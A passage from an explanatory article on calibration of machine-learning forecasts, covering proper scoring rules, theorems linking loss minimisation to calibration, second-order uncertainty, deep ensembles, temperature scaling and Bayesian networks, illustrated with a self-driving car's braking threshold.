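| A (40% for everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B (55% or 30%) | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.135 |
| C (80% or 0%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

System C has the best score, but System B has the highest possible resolution. Changing B's 55% to 100% and its 30% to 0% would remove its calibration error and bring its score to zero. Relabelling can't improve System A's score, because A gives every object the same number. A single score therefore doesn't show whether a system needs relabelling or better information, and a system with a calibration error can still score better than a perfectly calibrated one.

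### Every proper score is a mixture of decisions

The car's braking loss is itself a proper score when each forecast is scored by the loss from the action it leads to. The true probability leads to the best action, so no other forecast has a lower expected loss. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves the general result, which goes back at least to Leonard Savage in 1971, that a score is proper if and only if some decision problem generates it in this way. The braking loss is not strictly proper, because a wrong forecast can lead to the same action and the same loss as the true probability, as a forecast of 30% does when the true probability is 3%.

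Mark Schervish showed in 1989 how to build the familiar scores from such threshold decisions. Consider a user who acts when the forecast exceeds t, and scale the losses so that needless action has a loss of t and failing to act when needed has a loss of 1 − t. On this scale the car has t = 1/101, and its original losses of 1 and 100 shrink by a factor of 101. Each proper score for yes-or-no events is then, apart from an added constant, a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds:

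S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ w(t) · loss_t(q, y) dt

The Brier score has w(t) = 2 for every threshold. If the event happens, every user with a threshold above q fails to act, so the score is the integral of 2(1 − t) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)². The log score has w(t) = 1/[t(1 − t)], which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. At the car's threshold, this weight is about 25 times the weight at 50%.

These weights matter for the earlier object with a 3% chance of being an obstacle, where a forecast of 0.5% was dangerous for the car and one of 30% was harmless. A wrong forecast harms only the users whose thresholds lie between it and the true probability. The 0.5% forecast misleads users with thresholds between 0.5% and 3%, including the car, and the 30% forecast misleads those with thresholds between 3% and 30%. Both scores rank the two errors in the wrong order for this car, because they penalize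 the 30% forecast more. Its excess penalty is 117 times that of the 0.5% forecast under the Brier score (0.0729 against 0.000625), but only 8.5 times under the log score (0.247 against 0.029).

An engineer could put all the weight at 1/101, which would score the car by its own braking loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, would not work on that loss, because it is flat except for a jump at the threshold and so provides no slope to follow. The resulting probabilities would also be unreliable for decisions with other thresholds. A compromise is to spread the weight over a range of low thresholds.

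A network that could reach the true probability in every case would learn the same forecasts under any strictly proper score. The score's weights affect which errors remain when the network can't.

### Calibration in a limited class of models

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that minimizing a proper loss does not always give calibrated forecasts when the model cannot represent the true probability. This is the usual situation, because a real model can represent only some functions of its input. Many people still believe that minimizing a proper loss is enough, and the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, made this claim about logistic regression.

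Their counterexample has a single input, x, which could be a sensor reading used to forecast whether an object is a real obstacle. In half the cases it isn't, and x is spread evenly from −3 to 1. In the other half it is, and x is spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of an obstacle is therefore zero when x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−ax−b)), which can't represent these two jumps. The log score is lowest at about a = 1.45 and b = 0. With those values, a reading of 0.9 gets a forecast of 79%, although only half of the objects with that reading are obstacles, and a reading of 1.1 gets 83%, although all of them are.

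Setting a = 0 and b = 0 gives a perfectly calibrated curve in the same class, flat at the base rate of 50%, but its log score is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the S-curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities. Minimizing the loss gave up calibration for much better discrimination. The miscalibration still matters for a car that brakes when the predicted probability exceeds 1/101. The S-curve never falls below 1.3%, so the car would brake for every object, including the quarter with readings below −1, which are all harmless.

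Relabelling the outputs corrects these forecasts. Changing every forecast below 19% to zero, every forecast above 81% to 100%, and everything between to 50% lowers the log score to 0.35 and makes the forecasts calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling lowers the expected loss. For example, if 70% of the cases with a forecast of 70% turn out true, propriety guarantees that no other number would score better for them. If only 50% turn out true, changing the forecast to 50% lowers the loss.

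A model can be calibrated even when its loss is far above the minimum, as long as relabelling its outputs (replacing each predicted probability with another) can't reduce that loss. Some model classes contain every relabelling of their own models. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf a probability, so relabelling only changes the leaf probabilities. If training has found the best leaf probabilities, the tree is calibrated on the distribution used to compute the loss. Logistic regression can't produce every relabelling, because it can only shift and stretch one curve.

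### From perfect to approximate calibration

A neural network can't produce every abrupt relabelling, and nobody expects perfect calibration from it. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a version with error bounds. They measure calibration with the smooth calibration error. Imagine a critic who sees only the forecast and bets on whether it is too low or too high. The stake η(q) lies between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the forecast does. The smooth calibration error is the best average profit the critic can make:

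smCE = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))]

Unlike expected calibration error, it needs no bins and doesn't jump when forecasts move slightly. The second quantity is the post-processing gap, pGap, which is the largest reduction in the Brier score from a relabelling whose adjustments also change gradually. The theorem is

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE

The left-hand inequality is the useful one for a developer. If no gradual relabelling lowers the expected Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. To prove the inequality, let β be the critic's average profit. Shifting each forecast by β times the critic's stake changes the Brier score by −2β² plus β² times the average squared stake. No stake exceeds 1 in size, so the score falls by at least β².

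Neither bound can be tighter. A forecast of 60% for a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and relabelling it to 50% lowers the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, so the gap is exactly the lower bound of 0.1². The gap is close to the upper bound when a system gives 40% to events that never happen and 60% to an equal number of events that always do. The smooth calibration error is then 0.04, and the gap is 0.07, just under the upper bound of 0.08.

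The log score needs a different kind of relabelling. Suppose two equally common types of case have true probabilities of 10% and 90%, and a model forecasts almost 0% and almost 100%. The smooth calibration error (smCE) is only about 0.05, but the amount by which relabelling can improve the log score grows without limit as the forecasts approach certainty. Błasiok and colleagues therefore adjust the logit, ln[q/(1 − q)], which a network computes just before converting it to a probability, and cap the adjustment at 4 in either direction. If G is the resulting gap, smCE² ≤ G/2, so a small gap again guarantees a small calibration error.

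### Why large networks may qualify

These theorems are relevant to a large network if, after training, no gradual relabelling of its predictions would noticeably lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. A gradual relabelling is a simple function of one number, so a deep network can represent it with a few extra layers. If such layers would noticeably lower the test loss, the developers of a leading model would probably have added them. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches of examples, might also find the improvement within the existing layers.

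Błasiok and colleagues turn part of this argument into a proof for an idealized training method. The method chooses the model that minimizes the Brier score plus a complexity penalty of λ per unit. Gradually relabelling a model's predictions adds at most one unit of complexity. If the chosen model had a post-processing gap above λ, relabelling it would lower the total, which contradicts its being the minimum. Its smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ, or 0.1 when λ = 0.01. The proof assumes that the method finds the global minimum over a class that contains all the gradual relabellings. Some theorists believe that gradient descent on neural networks behaves as if it had a complexity penalty, but nobody has identified the penalty, and Błasiok and colleagues say that their link to real networks is heuristic.

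The argument fails when a network overfits, because the theorem is about the loss on the whole population of cases, while training reduces the loss on the training set. A network that memorizes a small data set can push its training loss almost to zero by giving every training label a probability near 100%. No relabelling of its predictions would then improve the training loss, but on new cases its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and lowering that confidence would reduce the loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Models that see most of their training examples only once have less opportunity to memorize, so their training and test losses stay close together.

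The remedy for an overfitted network is to fit the relabelling on held-out cases, as temperature scaling does with a single adjustable number. The theorem also suggests a test developers can run. If relabelling lowers a proper score on fresh cases, the network was miscalibrated. Finding no improvement within one narrow family of relabellings is weaker evidence that the network was calibrated, since another relabelling might still help. The proofs cover only yes-or-no events, although Błasiok and colleagues expect them to extend to more labels.

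### Why one outcome cannot reveal reducible uncertainty

A single forecast of 50% can't distinguish the fair coin from the earlier coin that always lands the same way, when we don't know which way. To distinguish them, a network could output a second-order forecast, which is a distribution over possible values of the probability. This distribution would put all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the other coin. Evidential deep learning and several related methods train networks to produce such distributions directly by minimizing a loss.

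No loss that compares a second-order forecast (a distribution over probabilities) with one outcome can be strictly proper. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that it always lands on the same side but considers either side equally likely. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If reporting "the probability is exactly 50%" is uniquely best for the first person, it is also uniquely best for the second, even though it misstates the second person's belief. The same holds for any two beliefs with the same mean, because the chance of an outcome depends on the belief only through its mean.

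Bengs and colleagues examined the losses that developers use for networks that report a distribution over probabilities. The simplest one averages the ordinary loss over that distribution. With the Brier score, this average is (m − y)² + V, where m and V are the distribution's mean and variance and y is the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Because variance can only add to the loss, the best report is always a single point. A network predicting coin flips therefore minimizes its loss by reporting one exact value for the coin's bias, whether it has seen ten flips or ten million.

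Developers therefore add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a uniform distribution, but the reported uncertainty then depends heavily on λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated flips of a fair coin and computed the entropy of the best report, which can range from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After ten flips, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. After 100,000 flips, it was still 4.9 with λ = 10, although the flips had established the probability of heads almost exactly. A coin that landed heads 5% of the time gave similar entropies for most settings. Their theorems show that a λ that is too small keeps the report at a single point, while one that is too large prevents it from ever converging on the true value. They acknowledge that their proofs might not cover some values of λ between these ranges.

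Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) tried to rule out every reasonable loss in a second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They state that no loss that meets either of two sets of conditions is proper, and note that these conditions don't cover every possible loss. One part of the theorem seems too broad. The Brier score of the mean, (m − y)², meets the first set of conditions, yet it is proper because an honest report always has the right mean. It isn't strictly proper, because it ignores the spread. The two-coin argument avoids this problem and supports the practical conclusion that a loss on single outcomes can't make an honest report of reducible uncertainty score better than every alternative.

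Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about reducible uncertainty must be Bayesian and needs a prior. They reason that second-order training data can't exist because each case has one fixed true probability, so there is no sample of probabilities to learn from.

### Two outcomes for the same case

The argument from the two coins fails as soon as the loss can use two flips of the same coin, because the joint predictions differ. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this difference. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a network with the ordinary log score to predict the first answer, then the second after seeing the first. If the network already knows the true distribution of answers, seeing one of them doesn't help. For a given answer, the estimated variance of its true probability is

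V = P(first) · [P(second | first) − P(first)]

P(first) is the probability that the first response is this answer, and P(second | first) is the probability of getting it again. V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for heads on the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the one-sided coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the forecasts for pairs are calibrated, V equals the variance of the true probabilities among the cases that the network cannot distinguish.

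Bengs and colleagues wanted a loss that reveals a network's belief about one fixed probability. Johnson and colleagues instead use this variance to measure how much the probability varies across a group of cases, and the data do contain evidence of that variation. For a robot choosing among many untried routes that look alike, the relevant quantity is the variation across the group.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number k of labels per case. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast for every X-ray in a group. Either every X-ray is ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which. With one label per X-ray, half the labels are yes in both situations. With labels from two independent doctors,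 the doctors disagree on half the X-rays in the first situation and on none in the second. Two labels per X-ray are enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when uncertainty is measured by variance. More labels give a fuller estimate of how the label probabilities vary across the group, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

The method needs repeated, independent outcomes for the same case. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome happens only once per patient. Two doctors can label the same scan, but their agreement measures how doctors read scans, and both may make the same mistake about what happens to the bone. A robot can drive the same route twice, though traffic on consecutive trips may not be independent. A second frame of an object on the road from the same camera is not an independent outcome.

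Ensembles are another way to avoid the limit. Each member minimizes an ordinary proper score, and the disagreement between members measures reducible uncertainty. Fishkov and colleagues use ensembles to estimate how much worse a forecast is than the truth. No scoring rule guarantees that the disagreement has the right size. Johnson and colleagues give an example in which a function changes too quickly in one region for the networks to follow. With plenty of data, the members converged on the same wrong curve and disagreed very little, even though their forecasts were far from the true probabilities.

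The limit matters for exploration, though not for a single braking decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that loss minimization can't account for reducible uncertainty. Deciding whether to think longer is a more hopeful case, because developers can observe the result of further thought. They can let a model finish its reasoning, record whether the new answer is right, and use a proper score to train an ordinary forecaster of that outcome.

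### What calibration guarantees a decision maker

If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a user who sees only the forecast can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. This holds for any set of losses, because each set corresponds to a proper score, and relabelling calibrated forecasts can't improve a proper score.

Approximate calibration is harder to turn into a guarantee. Suppose a system gives 49% to events that always happen and 51% to events that never do, in equal numbers. Its smooth calibration error is only 0.005, because moving each forecast by one percentage point would produce a calibrated forecast of 50% for everything. Its Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that the constant forecast would get. But a user who acts only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong decision every time.

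The average gap between forecast and frequency, measured without bins, does limit the harm to users. If the losses from needless action and failure to act are scaled to sum to 1, a gap of g adds at most g to the expected loss. The car's two losses sum to 101, so a gap of 0.01 can add as much as 1.01 per encounter. Always braking never incurs a loss above 1, so a gap of one percentage point, though excellent by the standards of most evaluations, doesn't guarantee that using the forecast is better than always braking.

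The worst case requires many forecasts to be just on the wrong side of the threshold. If forecasts were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and each was one point too low, only 1% of them would make the car take the wrong action, and the average extra loss would be about 0.005 instead of 1.01. A measure designed for decisions should distinguish these two cases.

In 2023, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues proposed such a measure, called U-calibration, for a forecaster who doesn't know the user's costs. It measures how much worse a user does by following the forecasts than by repeating the best single action in every case, and takes the largest shortfall among all users whose losses stay within fixed limits. Forecasts can have a U-calibration error of zero without being calibrated. System B, which gives 55% for every obstacle and 30% for every harmless object, is an example. Users with thresholds below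 30% always act and those with thresholds of 55% or more never do, which is the best fixed action for them. Users in between get every case right. The system with 49% and 51% does badly, because a user with a threshold of 50% would do better to ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a good result on one score, such as the Brier score, doesn't guarantee a small shortfall for every user.

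In 2024 Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu studied a more demanding comparison, which uses the best relabelling of the forecasts instead of the best fixed action. System B fails this test. A user with a threshold just under 30% stops for all six harmless objects and could avoid all of those stops by relabelling the forecasts. On the scale where the two losses sum to 1, that user loses almost 0.18 per object, the largest loss for any threshold. U-calibration is for checking that no user is worse off for trusting the forecasts, while Hu and Wu's measure is for checking that no user could do better without further information.

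Both comparisons assume that a user's costs are the same in every case, and if they vary, calibration over all cases together may not be enough. The bank in the earlier example should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 23% and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. Suppose a model gives every payment a 3% probability of fraud, while the true rate is 2% for the small payments, which make up three quarters of the total, and 6% for the large ones. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but the bank approves every large payment when it should refuse them all. The bank needs a model that is calibrated for each payment size separately. Błasiok and colleagues cite a related result that minimizing squared error over sufficiently deep networks also gives calibration within groups that smaller networks can identify. Like their main theorem, this result applies to the loss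 on the whole population, so a bank would still have to check calibration for the large payments on fresh data.

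## Benchmark measurements of classifiers and ensembles

A network trained with a proper score is calibrated if no gradual adjustment of its predicted probabilities would lower its loss on new cases. Whether real networks meet that condition has to be measured, and the results have changed with each generation of networks. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no problems. By 2017, researchers were finding that much larger image classifiers were poorly calibrated.

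### Overconfident image networks and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above that accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose as networks became deeper or wider. It was also higher in networks with batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, and in networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

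The study's training curves show the overfitting described in the previous section, although the study doesn't claim that these choices cause overconfidence. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on the same images got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of such a network will therefore get overconfident predictions.

Temperature scaling corrects this after training. For each label k, a classifier computes a number z_k, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T:

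p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log score on held-out cases. Suppose a car's classifier gives an object logits of 5 for shadow, 2 for plastic bag and 0 for pedestrian. With T = 1, which leaves the network's output unchanged, the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. With T = 2, they are 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%. Shadow is still the top label, so accuracy doesn't change. But the probability of a pedestrian rises above the car's braking threshold of 1/101, so the car now brakes. Adjusting T alone was surprisingly effective on most of the data sets in the 2017 study.

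In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that recent image models were among the best calibrated, especially those built without convolutions (small filters applied across the whole image). Neither model size nor pretraining amount fully explained their better calibration, so the researchers concluded that network design mattered. In 2025, Achim Hekler and colleagues found that several large pretrained image models tended to be underconfident on familiar kinds of images. Developers therefore can't assume that a neural network is overconfident, and a correction that only lowers confidence would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

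### How to build a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble changes the forecast by averaging several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start by training each network with a proper score. For labels, this is usually the ordinary log score. For a quantity such as distance, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes the log score of a bell curve with that mean and variance. Apart from a constant, the loss is

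½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose a network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle is wrong by 2 metres. The loss is 2.00 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 1 metre, 1.19 if it predicted 2 metres, and 2.32 if it predicted 10 metres. The loss therefore penalizes standard deviations that are too small or too large. A common shortcut is to train several networks on squared error and use only the spread of their estimates as the uncertainty. On a small test problem with 20 training points, the learned variance worked better than this shortcut.

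The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse. An optional step makes an adversarial example from each input by shifting it by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss. The network trains on both versions, so that nearly identical inputs get similar forecasts. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

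In the last step, the ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities for labels. For quantities, it averages their means, and its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. If one network predicts that an obstacle is 20 metres away and another predicts 24, each with a variance of 4, the ensemble's mean is 22 and its variance is 4 + 4 = 8. Researchers usually treat the first 4, the average variance, as an estimate of irreducible uncertainty, and the second 4, from the networks' disagreement, as an estimate of reducible uncertainty.

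### The comparison with Monte Carlo dropout

The main alternative at the time was Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running each input through the network several times and averaging the results. It requires training only one network.

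Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with published Monte Carlo dropout results on ten regression data sets. The ensembles had the better average log score on eight, although on several of these the difference was small compared with the variation between repeated runs. However, their estimates had larger typical errors on eight of the ten, which the paper attributes to training on the log score instead of squared error. The ensembles' advantage was therefore in estimating how large the errors might be.

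On the digit and house-number datasets, ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout on accuracy, log score and Brier score. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, the only comparison was between different numbers of networks. One network had an error rate of 22.2% and a log score of 0.96, five had 19.1% and 0.81, and ten had 18.7% and 0.79, so most of the gain came from going from one network to five.

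They also tested digit-trained networks on letters, so every possible answer was wrong. Monte Carlo dropout was highly confident about some of the letters, while the ensemble's predictions became much less certain as it gained members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Disagreement can reveal that an input is unfamiliar, but not when the members all classify it the same way.

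### Calibration under distribution shift

Letters are an extreme case of distribution shift. A car is more likely to encounter familiar objects in rain or blur. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ordinary networks, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian approximations on increasingly distorted data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths.

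Temperature scaling gave low calibration error on undistorted photographs, but the error rose sharply as distortion increased. T is fitted to correct overconfidence on the held-out cases, and a network that is more overconfident on blurred images needs a larger T. Ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE under strong distortion. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more weights.

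Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that fits a simple probability distribution over the weights, did better on the simpler task of classifying handwritten digits. It had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on normal images, but by far the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated or moved sideways. It was also less often wrong with high confidence.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues measured the size of these effects in a smaller test, reported in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026). They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and tested it on normal photographs and on photographs with the strongest distortions.

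| Method | ECE, normal | ECE, distorted | Accuracy, distorted | Log score, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | 2.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 2.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 1.68 |

Assigning 10% to each of the ten labels would give a log score of 2.30. On distorted photographs, the single network scored worse than that, despite choosing the right label more than half the time, because it assigned such high probabilities to its wrong answers. The ensemble scored much better, but its probabilities were still far from reliable. Its accuracy was 57.5%, and its average confidence was about 78% if its calibration error was all overconfidence. On normal photographs, the ensemble's calibration error was less than one percentage point, which gave little indication of this problem.

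### When averaging makes calibration worse

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence in its top label can never exceed the members' average confidence in theirs, and it is lower when they disagree on the label. Suppose one network gives "obstacle" 90% and "harmless" 10%, while another gives them 40% and 60%. The networks' average confidence in their top labels is 75%, but the ensemble's top label is "obstacle" at 65%.

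This helps when the members are overconfident. But if they are already calibrated, with an average confidence and accuracy of 80%, and averaging raises accuracy to 84%, the ensemble is underconfident by at least four percentage points, because its average confidence is at most 80%. Rahul Rahaman and Alexandre Thiery made this objection in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021). They found that ensembling could worsen calibration when the networks had already been trained with a technique such as mixup, which blends pairs of training images and makes networks less confident. They recommended averaging the predictions first and then applying temperature scaling. On problems with little training data, this roughly halved the ECE of standard ensembles.

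The same thing can happen with numerical forecasts. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) forecast California house prices and found that every method overstated its uncertainty. The single network was the best calibrated. The other methods added the disagreement between their members to a variance that was already too large.

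Despite their poorer calibration, the ensembles had better log scores than the single network on the same houses. Recalibrating them on held-out cases could remove much of the calibration error while keeping the accuracy gained by averaging.

### Whether Bayesian networks do better

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argue that deep ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian inference rather than an alternative to it. They say a Bayesian method is distinguished by averaging over many settings of the weights instead of relying on one. Many different settings of a large network fit the training data well. Variational methods usually describe the region around one such setting, while the members of a deep ensemble end up in several separate regions. On this view, the ensemble approximates the Bayesian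 average better, and its success supports the Bayesian approach.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguish ensembles from Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and, as data accumulate, puts nearly all its weight on the best one. An ensemble keeps giving its members equal weight, which can work better when none of them is true.

Florian Wenzel and colleagues challenged Bayesian averaging in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They used careful random sampling to approximate the posterior more closely than the usual shortcuts do. Predictions averaged over this approximation were worse than those of a single network trained in the normal way. Predictions improved when the researchers sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power 1/T with T below 1. If two settings of the weights have posterior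 probabilities of 60% and 40%, sharpening with T = 0.1 changes these to about 98% and 2%. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this sharpening, which amounts to counting the same data ten times. If the sampling was accurate, the result suggests that the prior or the assumed relation between weights and labels was wrong.

Izmailov and other colleagues replied in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using a sampling method that needed far more computation and ran on 512 specialized processors. Their Bayesian averages beat both ordinary networks and deep ensembles on normal test data, and needed no sharpening. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. But their Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly under distribution shift, where advocates of Bayesian methods had expected the greatest benefit.

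These results do not support a general ranking of Bayesian over non-Bayesian networks. The most faithful Bayesian calculation performed best on familiar data, but it requires more computing power than most developers have. Among the more practical methods, deep ensembles have usually done best on photographs, whether or not they are classed as Bayesian. If a system only needs calibrated probabilities on familiar cases, an ordinary network with a correction fitted on held-out data may be enough.

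### Ensembles that share weights

If averaging works because the members have found different solutions, an ensemble of near-copies should bring little benefit. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020 to make ensembles cheaper, provides a test. All its members share one weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it entry by entry by a pattern made from two short vectors:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

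For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need four million weights. Four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

Zamyatin and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.032 for BatchEnsemble on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.034 for the single network and 0.007 for the deep ensemble. Their measure of disagreement between members was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller network trained on digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same answers, even on unfamiliar images.

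Blørstad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on seven tabular and time-series data sets, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles and generally did better than Monte Carlo dropout. Many of the comparisons were ties, and the experiments could have missed moderate differences because two of the data sets had only 569 and 442 cases, with a fifth of each held out for testing. On the largest set, which predicts income from census records, BatchEnsemble had a better log score and Brier score than the deep ensemble.

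Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble members can't differ enough in convolutional networks, which already reuse the same weights across an image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on digits, where the network had no convolutions. Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller image networks and shorter training than Wen's group, which may explain why Wen's group reported better results. Until someone tests both explanations in one experiment, developers who use an efficient ensemble should measure how often its members disagree.

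### Correcting probabilities after training

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger comparison of temperature scaling and its competitors. The researchers collected stored predictions from nearly 2,000 model and data set pairs, fitted each correction on one part of the data and measured the change in Brier score on another. Relabelling forecasts can't improve a model's discrimination, so any real fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. The score also penalizes corrections that merge usefully distinct forecasts.

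The benefit of correction depended on the kind of model. For older methods, such as decision trees and simple neural networks, on yes-or-no problems with tabular data, the best correction lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0036, with a margin of error of 0.0039. For recent tabular models on problems with more than two labels, the best average reduction was 0.0003, also within the margin of error. For image networks on yes-or-no problems, the best average reduction was 0.035. The image results come from only 13 experiments on three data sets, but they agree with the earlier findings that image networks often need correction.

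Temperature scaling ranked third on ImageNet, behind two of its extensions, but other methods did better elsewhere. For binary problems, the most consistent methods fitted a smooth curve with two or three parameters. More flexible methods did well only with suitable penalties against overfitting. Matrix scaling, which fits 10,100 parameters for a problem with 100 labels, was hardly better than temperature scaling, but a version with better-designed penalties had the best average result.

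The choice of score could reverse the ranking of methods. One method sorts forecasts into ten bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of the event in its bin. On yes-or-no problems with the older tabular models, it reduced ECE more than any other method but had the worst Brier score, worse even than the uncorrected model. Like System A in the first section, it improved calibration by discarding distinctions between cases.

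The Brier score and the log score could also disagree. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the held-out frequencies. On tabular problems with more than two labels, it improved the older models' Brier score by 0.0045 but worsened their log score by 0.14. If an event never occurs among the held-out cases on the lowest step, the function assigns it a probability of zero. If the event later happens, that forecast gets a Brier score of 1, only slightly worse than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%, but its log score is far worse. The difference between the two forecasts matters in practice, since a car set to brake at 1% would not brake at zero.

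CalArena does not compare Bayesian with non-Bayesian networks, and it leaves language models for later work. It also fits and tests each correction on the same data set, so it does not show whether the newer methods avoid temperature scaling's failure under distribution shift.

### What an average can hide from a decision

The usual ECE for classifiers measures calibration only for the top label. In the earlier softmax example, it would check how often objects rated 94.6% likely to be shadows were shadows, but not whether the 0.6% given to a pedestrian was calibrated, even though braking depends on that probability.

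Testing the small probabilities directly takes many cases. Suppose the classifier gives each of 200 test objects a 0.5% chance of being a pedestrian, and one of them is a pedestrian. That matches the forecast exactly, but if the true rate were 2%, twice the braking threshold, there would still be a 9% chance of finding one pedestrian or none. A benchmark with 10,000 photographs may have too few cases near the threshold to tell a safe forecast from a dangerous one.

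Some calibration measures also don't reflect the size of errors. For example, a few huge errors barely change how often house prices fall within a model's stated ranges, but they could ruin a lender who relied on the forecasts. Blørstad and colleagues repeated the Californian test after moving houses with extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. The single network still had the best calibration by this measure. Yet its typical error had risen from about 0.1 to 0.54 on a scale where prices run from 0 to 1, while the deep ensemble's had risen only to 0.18. The single network's average squared error was more than six times its average stated variance. The deep ensemble instead overstated its uncertainty, with a stated variance about 13 times its average squared error.

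For deferral, the ranking of cases matters more than the average gap. When Blørstad and colleagues forecast daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne, the single network made larger errors on the days when it was most certain. A system that passed the network's least certain forecasts to a meteorologist would have kept the ones that most needed checking. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble ranked the days correctly.

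Berta and colleagues have released the predictions from all their experiments, so developers can measure such effects for those models and data sets by applying their own thresholds and costs, instead of relying on a published average. A car maker would still need labelled cases from its own cameras, including enough near the braking threshold and enough from bad weather.

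## Training experiments on language models' confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a huge collection of documents, and its loss is the log score of the token that came next. The theorems on proper scores therefore give some reason to expect a pre-trained model, also called a base model, to be calibrated. In the second stage, post-training, developers change the objective to make the model follow instructions and solve problems. Experiments that compare models before and after post-training show how it affects their confidence.

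### How next-token training can produce calibration

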